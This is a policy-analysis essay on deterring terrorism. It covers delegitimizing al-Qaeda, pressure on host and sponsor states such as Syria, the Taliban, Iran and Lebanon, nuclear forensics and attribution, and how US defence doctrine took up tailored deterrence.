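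In the RAND paper *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, Morral and Jackson (2009) call this problem risk transfer, the possibility that deterring an attack on one target increases the danger to another, which the defender may also value highly. Their paper is conceptual, not experimental, and they describe deterrence as poorly measured and poorly understood. Their concept implies that a government should judge a new barrier by its effect on likely alternative targets as well as on the protected one.

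Displacing an attack can also help, because changing plans takes time and money and gives the police more chances to discover the plot. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, argued for counting these burdens on attackers, but warned that groups adapt to recover what they lose. Hijackers responded to metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid. A barrier that seemed to bring large benefits in its first year may therefore deter much less after ten years.

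### How disgrace could deter

Wilner argued that terrorist groups depend on popular and ideological support, so a state can also hurt them by undermining that support, a strategy called delegitimization. A religious group needs its members to believe that God permits the killing, and it needs a wider community to provide recruits and money and to keep quiet about its activities. If a scholar they respect condemns an attack as murder, some of these people may withdraw their support. Leaders who expect this have a reason to call off the attack.

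The rebuke may also influence the bomber. A would-be martyr who expects to go to paradise has a lot to lose if the act turns out to be a sin. In *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, Long and Wilner (2014) argue that the United States and its allies can weaken al-Qaeda's recruitment by challenging the religious and political claims behind the story it uses to attract recruits and justify its violence.

Disgrace differs from ordinary punishment because it can grow with the success of the attack. Suppose a bombing has a 50% chance of success, and that if it succeeded the group would gain 100 but lose support worth 50 by killing bystanders. The loss of support reduces the group's expected gain from 50 to 25, less than the expected punishment of 30, so it holds back. A failed bombing that killed nobody might not lose it any support.

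Leaders who refrain from attacks because they fear losing followers have been deterred, while those who refrain because they have come to believe that killing civilians is wrong have been persuaded. These motives are hard to tell apart in practice, because leaders who fear a backlash have good reason to describe their restraint as principled.

### Al-Qaeda's arguments over killing Muslims

Al-Qaeda's leaders did worry that brutality would lose them support among Muslims. In July 2005 Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whose al-Qaeda branch in Iraq was bombing Shia Muslims and filming the beheading of hostages. Zawahiri warned that ordinary Muslims would not accept such acts and that the movement could not win without their support. He was mainly concerned about public opinion, since he suggested shooting the hostages instead of beheading them. Zarqawi's group called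 the letter a forgery after the US government published it, but most analysts think it is genuine.

Zarqawi did not stop, and that November his group bombed three hotels in Amman, Jordan, killing about 60 people, many of them guests at a wedding. Thousands of Jordanians protested, and Zarqawi claimed that he had not meant to hit the wedding. Pew Research Center polls found that the share of Jordanians with at least some confidence in bin Laden fell from 60 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2006. Public support had fallen, as Zawahiri predicted, but his warning had not prevented the attack.

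Bin Laden was still complaining in 2010 that affiliated groups were killing too many Muslims, according to letters that US forces found when they killed him the next year. In December 2013 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen attacked a defence ministry compound and killed doctors and patients in its hospital. After television footage caused outrage, one of the branch's leaders apologised, blamed a fighter for disobeying orders and offered compensation to the families.

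These cases are good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders thought public disgust harmed their cause, but weaker evidence that it deterred them, because most of the warnings and apologies came after the killing. The effect of disgust also depends on whose approval a group wants, since a group that recruits from a small, violent minority can gain from acts that horrify everyone else. Al-Qaeda disowned Zarqawi's successors in February 2014, and they soon took the name Islamic State, advertised their cruelty and attracted tens of thousands of foreign fighters.

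### Militants who changed their minds

Former militants have made some of the most damaging criticisms. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, once the leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad, had written books that al-Qaeda used to justify its violence. In 2007, while in an Egyptian prison, he published a work that condemned much of that violence as contrary to Islamic law. Zawahiri answered with a book of about 200 pages, probably because he thought his followers might take the criticism seriously.

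Whole groups have recanted too. Leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group announced a ceasefire in July 1997, but that November some of its members killed 58 tourists and four Egyptians at Luxor. The massacre disgusted many Egyptians, and the group then gave up violence and published a series of books explaining why. In 2009 imprisoned leaders of the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group issued a long religious study that rejected armed revolt against the government.

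Religious argument was probably not the only reason for either change. Egypt had jailed thousands of the Islamic Group's members and largely defeated it, and the Libyan leaders hoped to leave prison. Disgust after Luxor may have helped the defeated leaders win over their followers. A recantation can also depend on circumstances. When an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in 2011, several former members of the Libyan group took up arms again.

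### Why a hostile government is a poor messenger

Zawahiri attacked Sharif's arguments and also used his imprisonment to discredit him. He joked about a fax machine in an Egyptian cell and wondered whether it shared a line with the electric-shock equipment. Even readers who did not support al-Qaeda could suspect that a prisoner had written what his jailers wanted.

American officials are badly placed to argue from Islamic law that al-Qaeda's violence is unlawful. Al-Qaeda's followers already believe that the United States is at war with their religion, so they expect it to call their violence unlawful whether or not that is true. American praise can also discredit a cleric whose credibility came from his independence. Kamolnick's *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda* (2012) makes what may be a sound case against al-Qaeda's terrorism based on Islamic law, but it addresses its recommendations to US national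 security staff who plan such messages.

The people with the most influence over potential recruits are often people a government would hesitate to support. They include conservative preachers and former fighters who still approve of some violence, such as attacks on foreign troops. Supporting them openly would embarrass the government and weaken their influence, and supporting them secretly could do more harm if anyone found out. A government can more safely publish evidence from the terrorist group itself, as the United States did with the letters of Zawahiri and bin Laden. It can also avoid killing bystanders, because a group accused of murdering Muslims will respond by pointing to the Muslims its enemy has killed.

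## When does pressure on a host or sponsor state restrain a group?

Indirect deterrence means pressing a third party, such as a host state, to restrain a group. It can be used even when the terrorists themselves are hard to find, because the government of the country they operate from is easy to find. In an example from Sin, the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for any attack on American interests by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement Iran supports, which gives Iran a reason to hold Hezbollah back.

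According to Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, Robert Harkavy's main question when he wrote about "triangular deterrence" in 1998 was how a rogue state too weak to threaten the United States directly might deter it by threatening a smaller American ally nearby. Wesley (1999), in *Triangular deterrence*, thought Iraq and North Korea had adopted this strategy. Pressure on a host state can fail in more ways, because the host has to act against the group, whereas the ally in Harkavy's triangle doesn't have to do anything for the threat to work.

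### A chain with four links

Pressure on a state restrains a group only if four things happen: the threat reaches the government, the government prefers to comply, it has the means to restrain the group, and the group gives way. If each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the pressure works about 41 percent of the time. If the government has no means of restraining the group, the threat will fail however frightening it is.

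According to Sobelman, a state that cannot hurt a resilient opponent looks for a government with leverage over that opponent. In 1938 Nazi Germany got Britain and France to force concessions on Czechoslovakia, which depended on them for protection. In 1973 the Soviet Union pushed the United States to restrain Israel, which depended on American arms. In the 1990s Israel tried to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah but failed.

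A government's willingness to act against a group also depends on its ability to stop the group's attacks. Suppose a government expects an 80 percent chance of air strikes if attacks from its territory continue. The strikes would do it 100 units of harm, and moving against the group would do it 30, in casualties and lost support. If its army has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attacks, acting cuts the expected harm from air strikes from 80 to 8. That reduction of 72 is greater than the 30 units of harm from acting, so the government acts. If the army has only a 20 percent chance, acting reduces the expected harm by just 16, so the government does nothing. Doubling the severity of the strikes would raise that reduction to 32, enough to make the weak government try, but it would still fail four times out of five.

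The threat of air strikes also gives a government no reason to restrain a group if it expects to be struck whatever it does. Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that coercion often fails for this reason, and that strong states get their way only about a third of the time.

### Sponsors, tolerant hosts and weak governments

A state sponsor wants at least some of the attacks, so pressure has to make it give up something it values. A tolerant host doesn't direct the attacks but puts up with the group because the group is useful, popular or hard to fight. A weak government may want the group gone but lack the soldiers or political support to remove it. Threats give such a government more reason to act but don't make it more able to do so.

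A government can fit more than one description. In 2026, Iraq's government was helping to pay for militias it could not control. It tried to stay out of that year's war between Iran and the United States, but Iran-aligned Iraqi militias attacked American bases anyway. According to the Soufan Center's *Iran Taps Its Axis of Resistance for Reinforcement* (2026), these militias belong to a state force with a $6 billion government budget but often act on their own.

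### Is the problem strength or will?

In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied 70 years of Israeli pressure on neighbouring governments that hosted armed groups. They argue that such pressure works better on strong governments than on weak ones, unlike in ordinary conflicts between states, because only a host with political cohesion and working institutions can control a group on its soil. Pressure on a weak regime is unlikely to reduce attacks, however powerful the state applying it.

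One explanation for why states keep pressuring weak hosts is "strategic culture", meaning inherited beliefs about when force is appropriate. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a minister asked Israel's military chief, Dan Halutz, whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this was "not my business".

In *Not in your backyard*, Keren Fraiman (2010) had already questioned the emphasis on weakness, arguing that although some states are too weak to act, inaction more often reflects their priorities. Jordan increased its border patrols in the 1950s and expelled Palestinian fighters in the 1970s despite limited resources. Pakistan surprised many observers with its offensive against militants in the Swat valley. In Fraiman's view, a host's willingness to act depends mainly on what it would lose by doing so. It stands to lose more if it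 shares the group's foreign-policy goals, if the group can threaten the regime, or if much of the population considers the group legitimate.

The two sides interpret the same case differently. Palestinian fighters raided Israel from Egyptian-held territory in the early 1950s, and Egypt largely prevented such raids after the 1956 Suez War. Pearlman and Atzili say earlier Egyptian governments had wanted to stop the raids but lacked the authority, which President Nasser gained after the war. Fraiman says Egypt had actively supported the fighters and then changed its policy. The case cannot settle the dispute because the war also gave Nasser a stronger motive to avoid fighting Israel, as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge.

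Jordan is harder for Pearlman and Atzili to explain, though they could reply that a poor country may still have a cohesive army. To test their argument fairly, researchers would have to measure a regime's strength before they know whether it acted, because any host that succeeds will look strong afterwards.

### Three governments under pressure

Syria, the Taliban and Iran all had more control over their territory or their weapons supplies than a very weak government would, but they responded differently to pressure.

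| Government | Main demand | Did it prefer to comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 1998 | Stop sheltering the PKK | Yes, once war seemed likely | Expelled the PKK's leader within weeks |
| Taliban, 2001 | Hand over bin Laden | No | Lost power; bin Laden escaped |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Restrain its allied groups | Briefly, as part of a wider bargain | Support and attacks continued |

#### Syria and the PKK

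The PKK, a Kurdish group, began fighting the Turkish state in 1984. Syria sheltered the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and used the group as leverage in disputes with Turkey over territory and the water of the Euphrates. Syria promised in 1987 and 1992 to restrain the PKK but continued to support it.

In September 1998 a senior Turkish general, speaking near the Syrian border, warned that Turkey was losing patience. On October 1 President Süleyman Demirel said Turkey reserved the right to retaliate, and troops moved toward the border. Egypt and Iran mediated. Öcalan left Syria on October 9, and on October 20 Syria signed an agreement at Adana that called the PKK a terrorist organization and promised to deny it weapons, money and bases. Turkish agents captured Öcalan in Kenya the following February.

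This was compellence. Turkey could easily check whether Öcalan had left, and Syria could make him leave without fighting a civil war. Syria's regime was strong, and the PKK was useful to it abroad but not a major force inside the country, so the case fits both theories. It is one of three cases in Fraiman's doctoral thesis, also called *Not in your backyard* (2014). She found strong support for her view that a host's foreign and domestic ties to a group determine how the host responds to pressure.

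The result for the PKK was less complete, because Turkey deprived the group of one host without persuading it to give up violence for good. The PKK announced a ceasefire in 1999, largely because Turkey held its leader, but it kept bases in the mountains of northern Iraq and resumed fighting in 2004.

#### The Taliban and bin Laden

The United States had pressed the Taliban for years before September 11. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. The UN Security Council demanded bin Laden's surrender in 1999 and imposed sanctions, which it tightened in 2000, but the Taliban still did not hand him over.

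On September 20, 2001, President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps or "share in their fate". The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, understood the threat. An assembly of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but Omar refused to surrender him. In an interview that month, Omar said that doing so would betray Islam, and that if he had feared an attack, he would have given bin Laden up the last time the Americans struck. The limited missile strikes of 1998 may have made the new threat less frightening.

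Bin Laden was also valuable to the Taliban because his money and fighters helped them in Afghanistan's civil war, but they had limited influence over him. The 9/11 Commission reported evidence that earlier in 2001 Omar had opposed a major attack on the United States, yet al-Qaeda went ahead, so a host can be punished for an attack it did not want.

American bombing began on October 7. A week later a Taliban official offered to send bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped and the United States provided evidence against him, but Bush rejected the offer. The Taliban lost their last major city in December, but bin Laden escaped and lived for almost ten more years. The war destroyed al-Qaeda's main refuge by brute force after coercion had failed.

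#### Iran and its allied groups

In March 2025 President Trump said that the United States would treat every shot fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, as a shot fired by Iran. In May the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships, but they kept firing at Israel and sank two merchant ships in July. Because the United States was also bombing the Houthis before the May agreement, it is hard to tell whether the threat to Iran contributed to it.

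When Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iran that June, Iran's partners mostly stayed out. Asadian's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes them as largely unable or unwilling to intervene on the scale once expected. An article on the website of Kataeb, a Lebanese party that opposes Hezbollah, reports that Iran suggested that Hezbollah join the war and that the group declined. If so, Iran could not order Hezbollah to fight, and may not have been able to order it to stop. Iran still had leverage because it supplied the group with money and weapons.

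The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hezbollah and the Iraqi militias soon joined the fighting, and the Houthis followed a month later. According to The Soufan Center, the groups feared that Iran's collapse might destroy them too, but each also had its own concerns. The Houthis, for example, were wary of restarting their war with Saudi Arabia. Iran had little reason to restrain any of them, because it was already suffering the punishment that restraint was supposed to prevent.

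An offer seems to have achieved more, but only briefly. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. Its first clause called for an end to the war in Lebanon, according to Sharifi's *Iran Under Pressure To Act As Fighting In Lebanon Continues*. The Houthis paused their attacks on Israel, but Israeli strikes killed dozens more people in southern Lebanon. The wider ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships.

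Iran then relied on its partners again. Iranian officials cited in Ynet's *Iran mobilizes proxies to make Trump's war costly without triggering direct escalation* (2026) said the Quds Force, which runs Iran's military operations abroad, had coordinated the groups to disrupt shipping and raise oil prices while avoiding a direct clash with Washington. On July 28, the United States and Saudi Arabia bombed sites in Iraq and reportedly killed at least four Quds Force officers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026). The groups' attacks continued. By August, *Iran's allied militias prove their value in Tehran's widening war* (Ebrahim, 2026) described the groups as recovering and adding to Iran's leverage. In October, the Houthis launched a wave of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia.

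Those attacks resembled Harkavy's original triangle. Iran could not match American power, so it and its partners hurt American allies nearby. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its August 17 update that Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia served an Iranian effort to make the United States and its partners less willing to continue the war.

### When the sponsor denies responsibility

Sponsors often use armed groups because the sponsor's own role is hard to prove. A sponsor can supply the weapons, let the group choose when to attack, and deny ordering anything. A state that has threatened to punish the sponsor must then decide how much proof it needs before acting. This problem would be even more serious if the group had used nuclear material.

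A state can avoid the need for proof by announcing, as Trump did, that it will blame the sponsor for every attack. But the sponsor may then face punishment for an attack it tried to prevent, which gives it less reason to try. A narrower threat, to punish the sponsor only if it is proven to have delivered weapons or ordered an attack, would give it more reason to hold back, but also more reason to hide what it does.

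Denial also hurts the sponsor, because a state that insists it has no influence over a group cannot easily offer to restrain that group in exchange for something.

### The cost of pressing a weak host

Lebanon is an example of a state whose government has come under pressure to restrain a group but may not be able to do so. It agreed to disarm Hezbollah under a 2024 ceasefire with Israel, and its army removed thousands of rockets and missiles from the south. On March 2, 2026, as RUSI, a British defence institute, notes, the government formally banned Hezbollah's military activities, but the ban did not end them.

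Schenker (2026), in *Lebanon's Failure to Disarm Hezbollah Comes With a Price*, argues that Lebanon avoided confronting Hezbollah for fear of violence between its communities and so "effectively chose war with Israel". New Lines Magazine's *In a Ceasefire Between Hezbollah and Israel* instead describes the state as incapable of enforcing its ban. Brookings' *Lebanon between war and statehood* warns that the army could collapse along sectarian lines if it tried to disarm Hezbollah without enough political support. That risk limits what the government can do with its army and also gives it good reason not to send the soldiers, so the first two accounts differ partly in wording.

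People with no control over Hezbollah suffered much of the harm. Just Security's *Washington Is Backing the Wrong Lebanon Strategy* reports that Israel displaced nearly 20 percent of Lebanon's population and threatened to destroy more civilian infrastructure to make the Lebanese government act. *Hollowing Out Lebanon* (2026), a RUSI commentary, argues that Israeli pressure may discredit the Lebanese state faster than it weakens Hezbollah. People whose government cannot protect them may see more reason to support or join an armed group that promises to.

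Strikes against a group can also hit the state forces that would have to restrain it. In 2026, an American strike in retaliation for militia attacks killed seven members of Iraq's military at what Iraq said was a medical clinic. The Iraqi government, which needed American military assistance, said it reserved the right to respond.

Brookings recommends building up the Lebanese state and persuading Lebanon's Shia, the community Hezbollah draws on, that they will be safe without its weapons. This would take years, and Israel would still face attacks in the meantime. On December 1, 2026, the Lebanese government took a smaller step, deciding to pursue legal action against Hezbollah's smuggling. Thousands of the group's supporters protested, according to Critical Threats' *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026).

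## Can a state be held responsible for nuclear material that terrorists use?

A state that gives rockets to an armed group can often get away with denying it. Supplying nuclear material is harder to deny, because few governments can produce it and production leaves physical traces in it. After September 11, some American scientists and officials wanted to use those traces for deterrence. If investigators could trace the material in a terrorist bomb to its source, a government that had supplied it would have to expect retaliation as if it had carried out the attack itself.

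The threat is aimed at governments because terrorists would have trouble getting a bomb without them. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, a group could acquire one only through a state's deliberate act or negligence. Terrorists themselves may not fear discovery, since they may want the credit, according to *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by a working group of scientists for the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The scientists thought a better chance of identification might still deter specialists who worked for money.

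Even a small chance of discovery can be enough to deter a government. Suppose a government values a successful secret attack at 1,000 and gives it an even chance of success, for an expected benefit of 500. If it counts its own destruction as a loss of 20,000, any chance of discovery and retaliation above 2.5 percent should deter it. A president would want strong evidence before retaliating, but even if investigators could supply it in only one case out of three, this government would have good reason to hold back. The threat would be much weaker against a government that expected to be destroyed anyway or that ignored small risks.

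### What nuclear forensics can show

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from a nuclear explosion, to find out what the material is and where it came from. It is one part of attribution, which also draws on police work and intelligence about people, money and shipments.

Analysis is easier when police intercept the material before anyone can use it. Portable instruments can show whether it is a hospital radiation source, reactor waste or something suitable for a weapon. Within days, a laboratory can measure its impurities and its mix of isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in mass. Within about a month, analysts may be able to determine its age and processing history.

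"Age" here means the time since someone last purified the material. Plutonium-241, for example, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. If purification removed all the americium and the sample now contains equal amounts of the two, the purification took place roughly 14 years ago. A country whose first plutonium plant opened ten years ago could not have produced that sample.

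After an explosion, the crater would be too radioactive to enter for some time, so teams would collect fallout downwind and send aircraft to sample the drifting cloud. They would need samples from several places, because some elements condense sooner than others. The amounts can be tiny. The scientists wrote that a billionth of the bomb's fission products, a few hundred nanograms, would be enough for the main chemical analysis. They estimated how long the answers would take:

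| What investigators learn | Approximate time after the explosion |
|---|---|
| Whether it was nuclear | An hour or less |
| Whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium | Hours to days |
| The material's age, production and history | A week to months |
| The bomb's design | Weeks to months |

These times assume that the teams can reach the site and ship samples quickly. Some of the early answers would also narrow the search only a little. Finding that a bomb used highly enriched uranium, for example, would leave many possible sources, because in 2008 more than 40 countries had enough of it for at least one weapon. Plutonium would leave fewer, since seven countries had exploded a plutonium bomb and another six had enough plutonium from power reactors to make one.

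Even a perfect match would show only where the material came from, not whether the government gave it away, a corrupt official sold it or a thief stole it.

### Why missing samples matter

During the Cold War, American scientists analysed debris from foreign nuclear tests, and they usually knew which country had carried out the test. To identify material from an unknown source, scientists have to compare it with samples or records from known sources. The American Physical Society and AAAS group warned that the result would be less specific than a fingerprint and would, in most cases, rule broad classes of sources in or out.

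If the true source is missing from the records, analysts can still exclude other sources. With good records for three of five possible producers, they might rule out all three and be left with two suspects. That may help intelligence officers, but it is a poor basis for going to war. The governments the United States most wants to deter also have the least reason to provide samples.

In 2005 the New York Times reported that American scientists were nearly certain that uranium surrendered by Libya had come from North Korea. The scientists had no North Korean uranium for comparison and had reached their conclusion largely by eliminating other sources, a method that can fail if the list of possible sources is incomplete. Other experts considered the evidence inconclusive.

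A complete collection of samples of the world's nuclear material is impossible, and the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) calls it unnecessary. If scientists understand how a production method affects the material, they can predict some of the characteristics of samples they have never seen. The report recommends a programme to obtain foreign materials made by each method in use and to have weapons scientists and intelligence analysts study them together.

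### How good is the American capability?

In 2008 only about 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the US national laboratories. The physicists' group thought this was at least ten too few for routine work, and that an emergency would require two or three times as many. It expected a third to a half of the scientists to retire within 10 to 15 years.

The 2010 National Academies report *Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk* found that the United States had substantial abilities in the field but no operational programme. The work depended almost entirely on staff and leftover money from other programmes. An official told the committee that everyone wanted to use the capability when they needed it, but somebody had to pay to maintain it.

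The National Academies found that by 2021 techniques had improved, databases were fuller and exercises were more demanding. But funding had grown only until 2016, and most parts of the programme were still short of resources. The agencies had no common statement of what the programme needed to be able to do. Some officials assumed that the barriers to sharing secret data would come down in a crisis. The committee called this a mistake, because nobody had shown that the procedures would work.

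In January 2021 a presidential memorandum moved much of the responsibility for nuclear forensics from the Department of Homeland Security to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. This put the work closer to the laboratories that do it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* still called for greater investment in forensic tools to keep them "scientifically credible and internationally accepted".

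Little public evidence has appeared since then. In September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions, but detecting an explosion is a different task from tracing its material. The United States can clearly analyze nuclear material to help trace its source, but it is much less clear how quickly it could produce a result that other governments would accept.

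### What Washington has threatened

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on October 9, 2006. President Bush responded that the United States would consider any transfer of North Korean nuclear weapons or material to a state or group a grave threat and hold North Korea "fully accountable" for the consequences. He still maintained that terrorists could not be deterred, but he was trying to deter a state that might supply them.

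Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, announced a much wider threat in a February 2008 speech at Stanford University, which the White House published. It applied to any state, group or individual, and to chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices* reported that it also covered people who provided money, expertise or safe haven. The Washington Examiner's *The New Deterrence* welcomed the policy as a major step forward but described the speech as "little noticed", which is a serious problem because a threat can deter only people who know about it.

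The Obama administration renewed the commitment in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out US nuclear policy. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Posture Reviews*, this was the first review to put preventing proliferation and nuclear terrorism at the top of the nuclear agenda.

President Trump's first administration went further. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) repeated the promise to hold supporters of nuclear terrorism "fully accountable". It added that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would count as an "extreme circumstance", in which the United States could consider "the ultimate form of retaliation". The administration also planned an archive of nuclear materials to help trace an attack.

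In 2022 the Biden administration again linked forensics to holding states accountable, but its passage on nuclear terrorism did not mention nuclear retaliation. Trump's second administration decided against a formal posture review. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good" (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026), though he was not speaking about terrorism in particular. He has been leading a narrower strategy review, which was still unfinished in August (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). That review has concentrated on China, Russia and regional nuclear options, so the 2018 wording is probably the best guide to current policy on nuclear terrorism.

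Since 2006, officials have used the phrase "fully accountable" without saying what the punishment would be. This lets a president choose the response, and do little if the evidence is weak. Since 2008, the threat has also covered anyone "enabling" terrorists, which might or might not include a government that guarded its uranium badly.

### Should a careless state face retaliation?

Robert Gallucci, a former American diplomat who had negotiated with North Korea, argued in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006) that the threat should also cover states that let material leak. Anders Corr had proposed a "negligence doctrine" in 2005, which included threatening to overthrow offending governments. Colby argued for similarly widening deterrence in a 2008 article, long before he ran the Pentagon's review.

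There is a serious argument for holding a state responsible even if its nuclear material was stolen. When a threat covers only deliberate transfers, a hostile government can claim that thieves took the material, and forensics cannot disprove this. If the source state faces punishment either way, the excuse is useless, and every government with nuclear material has a stronger reason to guard it.

Michael Levi, a physicist and policy analyst, was an early advocate of using forensics to deter deliberate transfers, but in a 2008 report for the Council on Foreign Relations he opposed threatening military retaliation for leaks. Levi, Caitlin Talmadge and Michael Miller questioned whether threats against negligent states would be credible or just, and raised the possibility that they might stop a government from reporting a theft.

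The threat to retaliate is hard to make credible because two of the countries whose nuclear security has most worried American officials, Russia and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. If the United States retaliated against Russia after terrorists destroyed a city with stolen Russian material, Russia could strike back and destroy many more. Russian leaders know this, so they have reason to doubt the threat. A smaller country without nuclear weapons would have more reason to believe it, even if it had guarded its material at least as carefully.

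Rusten (2018), in *The Trump Administration's 'Wrong Track' Nuclear Policies*, considered whether holding the source state responsible would be just by imagining the United States as the source. In her example, an insider at an American nuclear laboratory gives Islamic State material for a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Few Americans would think Russia was then justified in attacking the United States, although the material would have come from an American government laboratory.

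The most damaging objection may be that holding states responsible discourages them from reporting thefts. Suppose a government discovers that nuclear material has been stolen, and expects a loss of 1,000 if terrorists use the material and investigators trace it. If the government reports the theft, other countries help with the search, and the chance of an attack falls to 10 percent. Its expected loss is then 100, because it has already admitted that the material was its own. If it keeps quiet, the chance of an attack is 20 percent, but investigators have only a 40 percent chance of tracing the material, so the expected loss is 80. The government is therefore better off keeping quiet, even though this doubles the risk of an attack.

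A milder penalty would be more credible, but it would not reverse this comparison. With a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the figures would be 10 and 8. Other motives for reporting, such as fear that the thieves might use the material inside the country, would then matter more. Exempting governments that report promptly would work better, because it would reduce the expected punishment for reporting to zero.

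A hostile government could abuse the exemption by handing over material and then reporting it stolen. Investigators would have to judge the report by other evidence, such as whether the government opened the site, produced its records and helped with the search. Some false claims might succeed, but that seems less dangerous than giving every government with a real theft a reason to hide it. The American Physical Society and AAAS group made a similar distinction. It recommended cooperating with most source states, but saw a use for threatening to punish a hostile state that was considering a secret transfer.

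### How often do investigators identify the attackers?

The fear that a state would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon, which had helped justify the invasion of Iraq, depends on the assumption that the state could stay anonymous. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested this assumption with data on a decade of terrorist incidents. They found investigators traced 73 percent of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the figure was 97 percent.

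They argued that once the group was known, identifying its sponsor would be fairly easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. They counted only one sponsor, Pakistan, as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They concluded that, for a state, giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal as using it directly.

They also doubted that a victim would wait for proof. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* recounts their example, in which Hezbollah attacks Israel with a weapon that Israel suspects came from Iran. They thought it absurd to expect Israel's leaders to hold back because some doubt remained. They advised officials to stop publicly worrying about anonymous attacks and to advertise their ability to find the culprit.

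The data are a limited guide to a nuclear attack. None of the incidents was nuclear, and while many terrorists want people to know what they have done, a group acting secretly for a state would have an unusually strong reason to hide. The percentages also measure how often the attackers were identified, but the threat depends on identifying their supplier. And attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or allied countries were rare, so a few unsolved cases would noticeably lower the 97 percent.

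The short list of suspects has also grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and by 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Two or three suspects are still few enough for forensics and intelligence to be useful, but identifying the source by elimination is riskier than it was in 2013.

Even so, the study is good evidence that a state could not count on staying hidden. A nuclear attack would prompt a far larger investigation than any bombing in the data, and even a chance of discovery much lower than 73 percent should deter a government that would lose everything if caught. As far as anyone knows, no state has given terrorists a nuclear weapon. Fear of being traced may be one reason, but a government would also be reluctant to hand its most powerful weapon to people it could not control.

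The argument does not extend to theft, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) points out in response to the study. A thief does not need a sponsor and could steal from any country with suitable material, friendly or hostile.

### The danger of accusing the wrong country

The impatience that Lieber and Press expect from victims helps deterrence before an attack, but afterwards it could lead a government to retaliate on suspicion and destroy a country that had nothing to do with the attack. If other states expect this, the promise to spare the innocent loses some of its value. The National Academies committee noted that forensics might be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country, as well as to identify the right one.

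After a nuclear attack, there would be intense pressure to name someone before all the evidence was in, and early findings might need correction. The physicists' group pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where supposedly well-informed agencies made premature and mistaken announcements. It feared that political pressure could lead to a "mistaken or opportunistic" accusation.

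The group therefore recommended a standing panel of scientists and senior officials, modelled on one that had reviewed evidence about foreign nuclear tests during the Cold War. The panel would tell the president what investigators knew, how confident they were and where the agencies disagreed. Including foreign scientists could make the findings more convincing abroad but would raise secrecy problems. Other countries would probably do their own analysis anyway, because the fallout would cross borders.

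## How did US defence doctrine take up these ideas?

In early 2006, the Bush administration published two documents that assumed some terrorists could be deterred. In February, the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2006), a statement of defence policy that Congress then required every four years, listed terrorist networks among the adversaries that American forces should deter. In March, the White House wrote in a new National Security Strategy that both "offenses and defenses are necessary to deter state and non-state actors". President Bush still repeated at West Point in May that terrorists could not be deterred. In December, U.S. Strategic Command, which was in charge of American nuclear forces, put the National Security Strategy passage at the front of its *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), which set out how commanders might deter such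 actors.

In 2006, officials still doubted that threats of retaliation would restrain terrorists. The Department of Defense wrote that enemies who were "loosely organized and with few assets of their own to protect" were considerably harder to deter than states by traditional military means. Officials had treated this as a reason to set deterrence aside in 2002, but now they took it as a reason to look for other kinds of deterrence, as the scholars had done.

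### Tailored deterrence

The Pentagon called its new approach tailored deterrence, which means fitting threats, denial and offers to the particular adversary and act. Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, presented the idea at a conference in December 2005. *New Triad 1* (2005), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, reported that he made it central to a follow-up to the administration's nuclear review. According to UPI, Henry thought deterrence was "still viable" but admitted that "we need help thinking this through".

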